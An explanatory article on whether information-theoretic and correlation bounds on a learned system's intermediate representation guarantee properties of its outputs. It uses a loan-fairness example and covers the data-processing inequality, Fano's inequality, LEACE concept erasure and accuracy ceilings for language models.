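# Do information-theoretic bounds guarantee how a learned system behaves from input to output?

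## Pipelines, measures of information and kinds of guarantee

Information theory measures uncertainty and how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in the 1940s to work out how far a message can be compressed without loss and how reliably it can be sent over a noisy line. Machine-learning researchers have since used its measures to set limits on trained systems. For example, a bank may want its internal encoding of customers to reveal almost nothing about their sex, or a software firm may want a program's public output to leak no more than a few bits of a secret key. In both cases, someone bounds a quantity at one point in a system and hopes that the bound constrains the final output. Whether it does depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

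### A loan system as a chain of random variables

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by hand. It usually works in steps, which we call stages, and we treat each stage as a random variable computed from earlier ones.

Take a bank that decides on loans. It receives an application file X, with income, debts, job history and so on. The file carries a protected attribute S, say the applicant's sex, and it carries S even where no field states it, since a first name or a career break can be enough to infer it. An encoder, typically a neural network, compresses X into a shorter list of numbers, the representation Z. A scoring model takes Z and returns a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

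S → X → Z → Ŷ

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) study systems with this structure in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. They focus on statistical parity, the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates, or the approval gap for short.

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) gives a practical reason to bound Z, even though the decision is what matters. In its setting, the data owner releases Z in place of the original records, and several unknown vendors use it for their own tasks. Z is the last thing the owner controls, because the owner cannot inspect scoring models that nobody has written yet.

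A trained network may well be deterministic, so the randomness in these random variables comes mostly from the applicants. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018) describes a system as a channel, a table of the probability of each output given each input, together with a prior, the distribution of the inputs. The system determines the channel, and the population that uses it determines the prior. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution, from which all the measures below can be calculated.

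For the calculations, let the two groups be equally large and let Z be a single bit that agrees with S three times in four. Call this the noisy encoder. Its joint probabilities are:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| S = 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

### The measures, on one or two bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty in a variable. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

H(S) = Σ p(s) · log(1/p(s))

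H(S) = ½ · log 2 + ½ · log 2 = 1 bit

Tulsiani (2025) shows in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that entropy lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of possible values. He also relates entropy in bits to the length of prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Every such code needs at least H(S) bits on average to convey S, and some such code needs at most one bit more.

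Conditional entropy, H(S|Z), is the uncertainty that remains in S, on average, once Z is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

I(S;Z) = 1 − (¾ · log(4/3) + ¼ · log 4) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

The same quantity is 0.13 nats in natural logarithms, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables and never negative, and it is zero if and only if they are independent (*COMP760, Summary of Lecture 13*). An information cap is an upper bound on mutual information.

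Conditional mutual information asks the same question when a further variable W is already known:

I(S;Z|W) = H(S|W) − H(S|Z,W)

It can behave oddly. Let W be 1 if the applicant's birthday falls on an even day of the month, and treat it as a fair coin that has nothing to do with S. Now replace the noisy encoder with one that outputs Z = 1 when S and W differ and Z = 0 when they agree (the "exclusive or" of the two bits). Call it the birthday encoder. Alone, Z is useless for guessing S. With W in hand it settles S completely:

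I(S;Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(S;Z|W) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Tulsiani uses the same three-bit construction to show that conditioning can raise mutual information from zero to its maximum, although conditioning never raises entropy on average.

Correlation is the more familiar measure. It is the covariance of two numerical variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Back with the noisy encoder:

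cov(S,Z) = E[SZ] − E[S] · E[Z] = 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8

corr(S,Z) = (1/8) / (½ · ½) = 0.5

Correlation is defined only for numerical variables, while mutual information also applies to categories such as job titles. Correlation measures only linear dependence. Zero correlation implies independence if both variables are binary, but not if either can take more than two values.

The remaining two measures compare distributions. Write P₁ for the distribution of Z among applicants with S = 1, and P₀ for its distribution among those with S = 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two:

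D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ p₁(z) · log(p₁(z)/p₀(z))

D(P₁‖P₀) = ¾ · log 3 + ¼ · log(1/3) = 0.79 bits

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose an encoder never output Z = 1 for the group S = 0 but still did so for three quarters of the other group. Then D(P₁‖P₀) would be infinite, while D(P₀‖P₁) would be only 2 bits. Tulsiani proves that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions coincide. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain in *Information Theory* that mutual information is the average KL divergence of each group's distribution of Z from the overall distribution, weighted by group size. For the noisy encoder, each group's divergence from the even split is 0.19 bits, which agrees with the figure above.

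Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. On a finite set it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P₁,P₀) = ½ · Σ |p₁(z) − p₀(z)|

TV(P₁,P₀) = ½ · (|¼ − ¾| + |¾ − ¼|) = 0.5

Total variation is the measure closest to behaviour. Tulsiani proves that the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance.

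### The data-processing inequality

The theorem behind most of the guarantees in this field concerns chains. Processing a variable cannot add information about what lies before it. For the loan system:

I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z)

The proof needs only the chain rule, by which the information that a pair of variables reveals about S is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds once the first is known. Expand the information in the pair (Z,Ŷ) in both orders:

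I(S;Z,Ŷ) = I(S;Z) + I(S;Ŷ|Z)

I(S;Z,Ŷ) = I(S;Ŷ) + I(S;Z|Ŷ)

The two right-hand sides are equal. If S → Z → Ŷ is a Markov chain, meaning that S and Ŷ are independent given Z, then I(S;Ŷ|Z) = 0 and the top line reduces to I(S;Z). The term I(S;Z|Ŷ) in the other line cannot be negative, so dropping it gives I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z). For example, if the scoring model randomly flips the noisy encoder's bit 10% of the time and otherwise copies it, Ŷ agrees with S 70% of the time, and I(S;Ŷ) is 0.12 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for I(S;Z).

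All the weight rests on the conditional independence. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) justifies it on the ground that the later algorithm acts only on the representation; if the encoder has removed all information about S from Z, every decision computed from Z is then independent of S as well. A scoring model may add randomness of its own, so long as that randomness has no connection with S. It may not have a side path, meaning any route by which S reaches the output without passing through the bounded stage. If there is one, the two expansions still hold, but they yield something weaker:

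I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z) + I(S;Ŷ|Z)

Polyanskiy and Wu interpret a term like the last one as the amount of information that flows along a direct edge from the start of the chain to its end.

That amount can be all the information there is about S. Suppose the bank uses the birthday encoder and also passes the date of birth to the scoring model, perhaps to check that the applicant is an adult. An auditor who tests either Z or the date alone finds zero bits about S. Yet a model that outputs 1 when Z and W differ, and 0 otherwise, reproduces S exactly, so the output carries the full bit even though the cap on Z is zero, the strictest possible.

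### What a guarantee quantifies over

Even if there is no side path and the cap is sound, it matters what the resulting statement covers, because people use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength.

An average guarantee bounds an expected value over a stated distribution of inputs. For the bank, an example might be that the approval rates of the two groups differ by at most five percentage points among applicants drawn from last year's population. The guarantee does not apply to individual applicants, and it may no longer hold if the applicant population changes.

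A high-probability guarantee holds except with a stated small probability, and its meaning depends on what is random. In the loan case, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 95% over the random sample of past files used for training, the bank gets an encoder whose approval gap is at most five points. The bank draws only one sample, and it can't tell from the guarantee whether that sample is among the at most 5% that produce a larger gap. A guarantee over the applicants would be a different claim, for instance that all but 1% of them receive a decision with some property. High-probability guarantees are common in practice because, as Biondi and colleagues point out, randomly sampling a system gives only approximate estimates, though these can be given confidence intervals.

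A per-input guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, regardless of how the inputs are distributed. In the bank example, one such guarantee would be that changing only the field for S never changes the decision for any file with an income between 20,000 and 200,000. Formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a program mathematically, usually targets claims of this form.

An average guarantee, however strong, does not imply a per-input one. Suppose the bank uses the birthday encoder again, this time with no side path, and approves a loan exactly when Z = 1. Half of each group gets a loan, so the approval gap and I(S;Ŷ) are both zero, and no average guarantee about parity could be better. But changing S on any file while keeping the birthday fixed flips the decision, so the system violates the per-input property on every file.

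Passing the per-input test does not guarantee a small approval gap between the groups either. A scoring rule that uses only income trivially passes the test, but it can still produce a wide gap if incomes differ between the groups.

### From a bound to a guarantee

A bound on Z becomes a guarantee about Ŷ only through a stated link, which is an inequality that relates the bounded quantity to a property of the output, plus the conditions under which it holds. Total variation gives the shortest such link. A scoring model that takes only Z maps it to an approval probability between 0 and 1, so its approval gap cannot exceed TV(P₁,P₀), by a result that Tulsiani proves. With the noisy encoder, the gap is at most 50 points for any such model, and the model that copies Z reaches that limit.

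For mutual information the link takes more work, and researchers used the measure for some time without one. Gupta and colleagues observe that earlier work often justified a cap on I(S;Z) by the data-processing inequality, plus the intuition that information and parity both measure dependence. The inequality does carry the cap forward to I(S;Ŷ), but, they write, "this fact alone implies nothing about statistical parity". A regulator who asks about approval rates gets an answer in bits. Their own theorem supplies the missing step:

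I(S;Z) ≥ g(π, Δ)

Here Δ is the approval gap of any decision rule that acts on Z, π is the share of applicants with S = 1, and g is a non-negative convex function that rises strictly with Δ. A cap on the left side therefore limits g, and inverting g gives the limit on Δ in percentage points. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) both start from this theorem to derive high-probability guarantees that cover every later model.

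The π in the formula matters a good deal. Suppose the noisy encoder stays the same, but the group S = 1 makes up 10% of applicants instead of half. Z is now 1 for 30% of applicants, and the mutual information falls to 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07 bits. The total variation is still 0.5, so a scoring model can still produce a gap of 50 points. A bank that capped mutual information at 0.1 bits would reject this encoder in the balanced population and accept it in the other, even though the worst-case gap is the same in both.

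A version of this problem arises in computer security, where the number of bits a program leaks determines little by itself about an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. Results such as Fano's inequality do link the two, but a program that leaks fewer bits can still make the secret easier to guess. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces an analysis by G. Smith of two programs that take a secret and publish an output. The secret is a 32-bit number, with all values equally likely. The first program publishes only the last five bits, so it leaks 5 bits. The second publishes the entire secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise publishes the number 1. Its leak, measured as mutual information, is about 4.2 bits. The second program is safer by that measure, but an attacker who sees its output learns the whole secret one time in eight, whereas a single guess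 against the first program succeeds about once in 134 million tries.

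## How a cap on information limits every later output

Suppose the bank has established that Z carries at most B bits of information about S, which is itself hard to do. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to every later stage that receives only Z, including any model that a vendor trains ten years from now. More computing power doesn't help, because the inequality holds for every function of Z, however hard to compute. This is the strongest way to get from a bound on one stage to a claim about the output. The bank still has to convert the bound in bits into a limit on behaviour, either on how often anyone can guess S correctly or on the approval gap.

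### From bits to wrong guesses

Fano's inequality applies when S can take k values and someone who sees Z guesses which one it is. Write e for the probability that the guess is wrong, and h(e) for the binary entropy, i.e. the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Then:

H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e · log(k − 1)

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, prove a version of this by splitting the remaining uncertainty about S into two parts. Finding out whether the guess is wrong takes at most h(e) bits. After that, uncertainty remains only if the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time. S is then one of the other k − 1 values, and identifying which one takes at most log(k − 1) bits.

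Since H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(S;Z), a cap of B bits keeps the left side at H(S) − B or more. Take 16 equally likely values, so that H(S) is 4 bits, and a cap of 1 bit:

3 ≤ h(e) + e · log 15

The binary entropy is at most 1 and log 15 is slightly less than 4, so any guesser's error rate e is at least ½ (51% without the rounding).

An encoder that carries 1 bit about S can reach this limit by outputting the true value 48.8% of the time and one of the other 15 values at random otherwise. But an encoder that outputs only the first binary digit of S also carries 1 bit, and the best guess from its output is right one time in eight. The cap rules out accuracy above 49% but doesn't determine how far below that a given encoder falls.

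The rounded form of the inequality, e ≥ (H(S) − B − 1)/log k, is useless when S distinguishes only two groups, because the right side is then never positive. In that case we need the exact form.

### From bits to an approval gap

Any scoring rule doubles as a guesser. Suppose the groups are equally large and a rule approves a share of group S = 1 that is higher by Δ than its share of group S = 0. Guess S = 1 for everyone it approves and S = 0 for everyone it refuses. The guess is right with probability

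½ · P(Ŷ = 1|S = 1) + ½ · P(Ŷ = 0|S = 0) = ½ + Δ/2

With k = 2 the term log(k − 1) vanishes, so Fano's inequality gives H(S|Ŷ) ≤ h(½ + Δ/2). Adding the data-processing inequality:

I(S;Z) ≥ I(S;Ŷ) ≥ 1 − h(½ + Δ/2)

A bank that wants to guarantee a certain gap can calculate the right side and use it as its cap:

| Largest gap allowed | Cap needed on I(S;Z) |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0018 bits |
| 10 points | 0.0072 bits |
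| 20 points | 0.029 bits |
| 37 points | 0.1 bits |
| 50 points | 0.19 bits |

The caps are tiny because the right side grows roughly with the square of the gap (about 0.72 · Δ² for small gaps), so halving the permitted gap means cutting the cap to about a quarter. A cap of 0.1 bits withholds nine tenths of the information about S but still permits a gap of 37 points. The bottom row shows the noisy encoder, whose 0.19 bits allow exactly the 50 points that a model copying Z produces, so the bound is as tight as possible for two equal groups.

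Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) prove the same upper bound on guessing accuracy in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, a paper about explaining image classifiers. Using a proof from a master's thesis by S. Meyen, they write the mutual information I as an average over the values of Z, where each value contributes 1 − h(accuracy at that value). This function is convex, so the average is at least 1 − h(overall accuracy). They also restate an older lower bound, which is that the best guesser is right at least (1 + I)/2 of the time.

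Together, the two results show that the number of bits determines guessing accuracy and the approval gap only to within a range. If Z carries exactly 0.1 bits about S, the best guesser is right 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the encoder, and the largest approval gap any rule can produce is between 10 and 37 percentage points. An encoder that reveals the applicant's sex in one file out of ten and nothing in the others gives the low end of both ranges.

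### A guarantee for every later classifier

For groups of unequal size, the theorem of Gupta and colleagues does the same job. Its function g has this form:

g(π, Δ) = (1 − π) · f(πΔ) + π · f((1 − π)Δ)

Here f is a known lower bound on KL divergence, close to v²/2 nats when the distance v is small. I(S;Z) is the weighted average of the two groups' divergences from the overall distribution of Z, so the proof applies f to each divergence.

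The proof bounds the approval gap by the sum of absolute differences between the two groups' distributions, but half that sum, the total variation, would be enough. For small gaps, this makes the resulting cap about four times stricter than necessary. The guarantee still holds, but such caps are already hard to meet.

*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* tests such a cap on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and the protected attribute is gender. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points, the theorem requires a cap of about 0.0044 nats, or 0.0064 bits. (If the theorem used total variation instead, the cap would be about 0.018 nats.) The method found encoders that met the cap in every trial, and the measured gap stayed near zero, far below the 20 points allowed, but meeting the cap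 made the predictions of income relatively poor.

The paper calls the constraint overly conservative and tests a looser version. To limit the gap to 8 points on the same data, it uses a cap of 0.32 nats, whereas the theorem requires about 0.0007. The looser cap is about half of all the information about gender in that dataset. The gap exceeded 8 points in at most 10% of trials. This result covers only the classifiers tested, and the paper acknowledges that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

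Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on Adult and on Heritage Health, a set of about 51,000 patient records. The task in Heritage Health is to predict an index of ten-year survival, and the protected attribute is age, divided into nine bands. They trained encoders to compress each record to eight numbers, with a penalty on information about the protected attribute, and then trained ordinary classifiers on those numbers. Varying the penalty produces a curve of accuracy against gap, and they scored each method by the area it covers, where 1 is the maximum. Their method scored 0.307 on Adult and 0.319 on Heritage Health, and the next best scored 0.251 and 0.202.

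These runs show a good trade-off, but they don't certify a cap. The training objective doubles the weight of one term because that worked better, and with this weighting it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on I(S;Z). The theorem would also be hard to use for Heritage Health. With more than two groups, the formula multiplies the gap by the share of the smallest group. For nine equal groups, limiting the gap to 10 points would require a cap of about 0.00009 bits, which is about twenty times stricter than the same formula requires for two equal groups.

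The most useful evidence may come from rival methods that had no cap. Several of them train the encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the protected attribute S from Z, and their test of fairness is whether the adversary fails. Gupta and colleagues took such representations and rescaled each number to a standard mean and spread, a routine step before training a classifier. Even a model no more complex than the original adversary could then predict S very easily, and some of the methods produced larger gaps than a classifier trained with no regard to fairness. Rescaling is reversible and so cannot add information, which means Z already contained information about S that a true cap would have excluded.

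### What the cap costs in accuracy

When the groups differ in the outcome that the system predicts, a small gap forces errors. Say that 80% of one group would repay a loan and 60% of the other, and that the bank approves everyone whom its model expects to repay. In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between the approval rate and the repayment rate, since the two rates can differ only if the model gets some applicants wrong. Adding up both groups:

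e₀ + e₁ ≥ |0.8 − 0.6| − Δ

If the gap is guaranteed to be at most 5 points, the two error rates sum to at least 15 points. If the groups are equally large, the model is wrong about at least 7.5% of applicants, even if the original files would have allowed a perfect prediction. In this population, repayment itself carries 0.035 bits of information about S, so an encoder capped below that amount cannot pass on enough information to predict repayment perfectly.

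Gupta and colleagues lose less accuracy by changing what the encoder tries to keep. They maximise the information Z adds about the outcome once S is given, rather than all the information Z carries about the outcome, some of which is also information about S. On Adult, the gap then fell sharply with only a slight loss of accuracy. This method brings a system closer to the floor but cannot take it below. The floor is also defined by accuracy against recorded outcomes. If those outcomes reflect past discrimination, for example because loan officers gave one group worse terms, some of the "errors" may be what the bank should want.

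The inequality does not determine how the errors split between the groups, which matters for a well-known objection to parity. A firm can equalise its approval rates by choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other. Gupta and colleagues reply that a cap on Z prevents this, because no method can tell from Z which group someone belongs to. That is right for every stage after Z, but the encoder comes before Z and may see S in the file. It could pass on the true repayment prospects of one group and, for the other, random values in the same proportions. I(S;Z) would then be zero, and the bank would be doing what the objection describes. Maximising information about the outcome discourages such an encoder, but the cap does not rule it out.

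### Accuracy ceilings for language models

If we replace S with the correct answer to a question, the same inequalities limit how often a language model can be right. The user now wants the output to contain the information, so the limit on information restricts performance.

Wan and colleagues study multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. For instance, to name the film adapted from a book by Frank Herbert, a model must first find the book and then the film. They define the demand β as the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the question and the accompanying text, and the capacity C as the entropy of the model's output. Fano's inequality then gives:

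h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) · log(k − 1) ≥ β − C

If all k answers are about equally plausible, the bound simplifies to Acc ≤ (C + 1)/β once β exceeds C + 1. The paper calls the drop beyond this point an accuracy cliff, but the formula describes a gradual decline. With C = 200, for example, a demand of 220 bits still permits up to 91% accuracy.

A test of this idea used 7,200 synthetic questions with one to four hops, in texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens (word pieces). The texts contain many near-copies of the relevant facts, and for questions with several hops the facts appear out of order. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, did well on short texts when told to reason step by step. On four-hop questions its score fell from 0.98 at 500 tokens to 0.49 at 4,000 and 0.09 at 10,000. On one-hop questions it still scored 0.96 at 10,000 tokens. Splitting each question into separate calls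 to the model raised the average score on two- to four-hop questions from 0.73 to 0.86.

The decline is real, but the theorem does not explain it. The experiment does not measure β or C. It assumes that demand grows in proportion to the length of the text and exponentially with the number of hops, then fits four parameters, including C, to 24 scores for each prompting method. A curve that flexible would fit many kinds of decline. The search for C covered only 20 to 400 bits, whereas an output of 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 68,000 bits.

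The definition also has a problem. The text contains all the facts needed to settle the answer, so β as defined is zero. The question is hard because finding the answer takes work, which entropy does not measure. If the text did leave the answer open, a longer output would not help, because the model computes its output from the question and the text, so the output cannot contain more information about the answer than they do.

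Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds a ceiling on that second case. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The model sees only X, so the data-processing inequality limits its output Ŷ to I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Dividing by H(Y) gives the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

R* depends only on the task, so a larger model or more training data cannot raise it, but additional context can. Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part that further information, such as a missing document or an unstated preference, would remove, and a part that remains because the task has no fixed answer, as in creative writing. Retrieving documents or calling a tool reduces the first part by changing X.

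R* measures a share of bits, not a share of correct answers. If 16 outputs are equally likely and the prompt narrows them down to four, R* is one half, but the best guess is right only a quarter of the time. If the same output is correct 99% of the time and the prompt carries no information about the exceptions, R* is zero, but a model that always gives that output is 99% accurate. Finding a ceiling on accuracy again requires Fano's inequality, which gives 71% for 16 equally likely outputs and 2 bits from the prompt.

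Majumdar illustrates the theory by comparing the best scores on public benchmarks with a measure of how closely the top models cluster. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the benchmarks with tightly clustered models have near-perfect top scores. On most writing benchmarks, the top models cluster well below the maximum, and question-answering benchmarks show both patterns. These results fit the theory, but no one has measured R* for these tasks. Models might also cluster below the maximum because of faulty answer keys, inconsistent graders or weaknesses they all share.

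### Why the results say what a system cannot do

A formal proof task has a ceiling of R* = 1 under Majumdar's definition, but a model can still fail to find the proof. The data-processing inequality sets only upper limits on later stages. An encoder that outputs the same number for every applicant satisfies any cap, and every scoring model built on it has a gap of zero, including one that rejects everyone.

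A lower bound on information would not fix this. Rong and colleagues restate the result that if a representation carries at least 0.5 bits about an outcome with two equally likely values, some rule can use it to predict the outcome with 75% accuracy. The bank's scoring model may not be that rule. So a cap can support the claim that no vendor can produce a gap above 10 points, but not the claim that the vendor's model will approve the people who would repay.

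Even the negative claims hold only if no information reaches the output by a path that bypasses the cap, such as a web search that a language model runs in the middle of an answer.

The distribution must also stay the same. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* assumes that all later tasks draw on the same population of files and protected attributes. Suppose an encoder reveals the applicant's sex only for one occupation, which makes up 1% of applicants and has as many women as men. I(S;Z) is 0.01 bits and the worst possible gap is one point. If the bank then takes over a lender half of whose customers have that occupation, and uses the same encoder on them, the figures rise to 0.5 bits and 50 points.

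Finally, the cap must cover the right S. A limit on information about sex does not limit information about age, and separate limits for two attributes do not guarantee a limit for the pair. Suppose half of the applicants of each sex belong to an ethnic minority, and Z is 1 for women in the minority and men in the majority, and 0 for everyone else. Z then carries zero bits about sex and zero about ethnicity. A bank that approves whenever Z = 1 has no approval gap on either attribute, yet it refuses every woman in the majority and every man in the minority.

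## Correlation bounds and what a nonlinear stage can recover

To cap mutual information, the bank has to know the joint distribution of S and Z, which is hard when Z contains several hundred numbers. The bank can compute correlation from just averages, variances and covariances, and force it to zero with a little linear algebra. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only some of the ways a later stage can use Z.

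### Zero correlation with a full bit of information

Let the two groups be equally large. For applicants with S = 0, an encoder outputs Z = +1 or Z = −1 with equal chance, and for applicants with S = 1 it outputs 0. The product SZ is then always zero, and so is the average of Z:

cov(S,Z) = E[SZ] − E[S] · E[Z] = 0 − ½ · 0 = 0

But Z² is 1 when S = 0 and 0 when S = 1, so a scoring model that squares its input recovers S exactly, and I(S;Z) is 1 bit, its maximum. Even a model that only applies a cut-off, approving when Z is above ½, approves half of the S = 0 group and nobody in the S = 1 group.

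John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, made the general argument in 2021 and again in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). In his example, engineers design a secure device so that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with its internal signals. An adversary later reads the internal signals from the leak using fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four signal values).

Such a leak is easy to build. For example, the device could emit +1 or −1 at random when an internal bit is 0. When the bit is 1, it could emit 0 half the time and otherwise +√2 or −√2 at random.

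| | Bit = 0 | Bit = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the square | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the fourth power | 1 | 2 |

The adversary needs only one more row of the table to ensure that an engineer who checks both the correlation and the signal's power finds nothing.

Wentworth argues that zero correlation rules out only linear dependence, while an adversary can search for any other kind. If the mutual information is zero, there is nothing to find. This assumes that the adversary has no third variable that reveals the signal when combined with the data, and that the engineers can confirm that the mutual information is zero. The argument applies to learned systems even without an adversary, because training is itself a search. If sex helps to predict repayment and Z² reveals sex, a flexible scoring model will tend to learn something close to Z².

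### When correlation is enough

If S and Z are jointly Gaussian, correlation determines everything. Take S to be a continuous attribute such as age. Knowing Z shrinks the variance of S by the factor 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation, and the entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Subtracting the two entropies gives

I(S;Z) = −½ · log(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.1 then means 0.007 bits, 0.5 means 0.21 bits, and zero means independence. These relationships can fail if the variables are individually Gaussian but not jointly Gaussian. For example, let S be Gaussian with mean zero, and let Z be S with its sign flipped with probability 1/2. Both variables are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, yet Z determines the absolute value of S.

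Correlation is also enough if every later stage is linear. With two groups, of which S = 1 has share π,

cov(S,Z) = π(1 − π) · (E[Z|S = 1] − E[Z|S = 0])

so zero covariance means that the groups have equal averages. Any score of the form a + bZ then has the same average in both groups too. The statement stops there. It concerns the average score, and the cut-off at ½ above shows how a 50-point approval gap can arise from scores whose averages agree.

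Another option is to measure covariance at the final score, which makes the earlier stages irrelevant. For any predictor and any number of groups, a lemma in *FairSplit* (2026) bounds the gap in average output by a constant times the square root of HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Here, HSIC amounts to the sum of squared covariances between the output and an indicator for each group. For two groups of equal size, the constant is √8 and the bound is exact. But this certifies only one scoring model, not every model that could use Z.

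### LEACE and its theorem on linear readers

Concept erasure means editing a representation so that later models cannot recover a chosen attribute from it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a method with a proof for linear models. Their theorem is that the following are equivalent:

- no linear predictor of S from Z does better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss;
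- Z has the same average in every group;
- every component of Z has zero covariance with every group indicator.

If the group averages are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant one under a convex loss. This is because replacing each record with its group's average cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. When the averages are equal, every record becomes the same point, so the predictor gives the same output for all of them. Conversely, if the averages differ, tilting a constant predictor slightly along the difference reduces the cross-entropy loss.

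LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from each record and "whiten" the result, i.e. transform it so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened records covary with S. For two groups there is at most one.
3. Take the part of each record that lies in those directions and undo the whitening.
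4. Subtract that part from the original record.

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[Z])

W is the whitening matrix, P is the projection onto the directions from step 2, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other map of the form "matrix times z plus a constant" achieves zero covariance with a smaller mean squared change to the records.

Suppose Z consists of two standardised numbers, income and years in the current job, with a correlation of 0.6, and that only income covaries with sex. Deleting income would remove the covariance with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces income with its best linear prediction from years in the job, which is 0.6 times that number. Because years in the job does not covary with sex, this also removes the covariance, but with a mean squared change of only 0.64.

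LEACE has no effect on the encoder that outputs +1, −1 or 0, because the covariance between its output and S is already zero. The output still carries the full bit about S.

### A linear model that brings the attribute back

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that whether a vendor who uses only linear models is safe depends on how many outcomes the vendor's model can choose between. Log-linear models compute one linear score per outcome and turn the scores into probabilities. Logistic regression is the version with two outcomes.

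Their counterexample places the data in the four quadrants of a plane. In the bank's terms, let Z be a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1, and let S be 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ, with all four combinations equally common. Both groups average to (0, 0), so no log-linear model can predict S better than a constant. Now the bank assigns each applicant one of four products by the highest of four linear scores:

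z₁ + z₂, −z₁ + z₂, −z₁ − z₂, z₁ − z₂

Each score is the highest in one quadrant. The first and third products go only to applicants with S = 1 and the second and fourth only to those with S = 0, so anyone who sees the product knows S. Every score has the same average in both groups, but choosing the highest is a nonlinear step. The data-processing inequality still holds, because Z already carried the full bit. But the statement that linear models cannot extract that bit no longer holds after the nonlinear step.

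For decisions with two outcomes, Ravfogel and colleagues do prove a bound on the approval gap. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts S with accuracy more than ε above chance, the approval gap of any linear approve-or-refuse rule is at most 2ε, again because any such rule can also be used to predict S. (They write 4ε because they add the gaps in approvals and refusals.) But zero covariance does not ensure that ε is small. With the encoder that outputs +1, −1 or 0, the cut-off at ½ predicts S correctly 75% of the time, so ε is 0.25 and the bound is 50 points, which equals the gap we found.

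They tested both cases on short biographies labelled with gender and profession and encoded by the language model BERT. After they used an older method to linearly erase gender from the encodings, logistic regression predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the majority gender. They then trained two log-linear models together, the first assigning each biography one of k labels and the second predicting gender from the label alone. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. These models were trained specifically to pass on gender through the labels, and ordinary classifiers for pairs of professions revealed much less about it.

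Ordinary training can still undo part of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT encodings of the same kind of biographies and measured the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognised a person's true profession. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased encodings. LEACE does not guarantee that this gap will close, because it equalises the genders' average encodings across all professions, not within each one.

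### Tests of erasure in 2025 and 2026

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image encoders. It scores each reader by how often it ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear reader always scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, linear readers scored 0.538 to 0.554, because LEACE makes the two groups' average representations equal only in the data used to fit it. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

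The same paper shows that equalizing group averages can cause a leak. In the earlier example, 80% of applicants in the first group and 60% in the second repay. If a linear score is d points higher on average for those who repay, the first group would average 0.2 · d more, all else equal. LEACE makes the group averages equal, so among people with the same repayment record, the average score must be 0.2 · d lower in the first group (assuming that repayment raises the score equally in both). Someone who knows who repaid can then infer S from the score. A linear score avoids this leak only if it contains no information about repayment.

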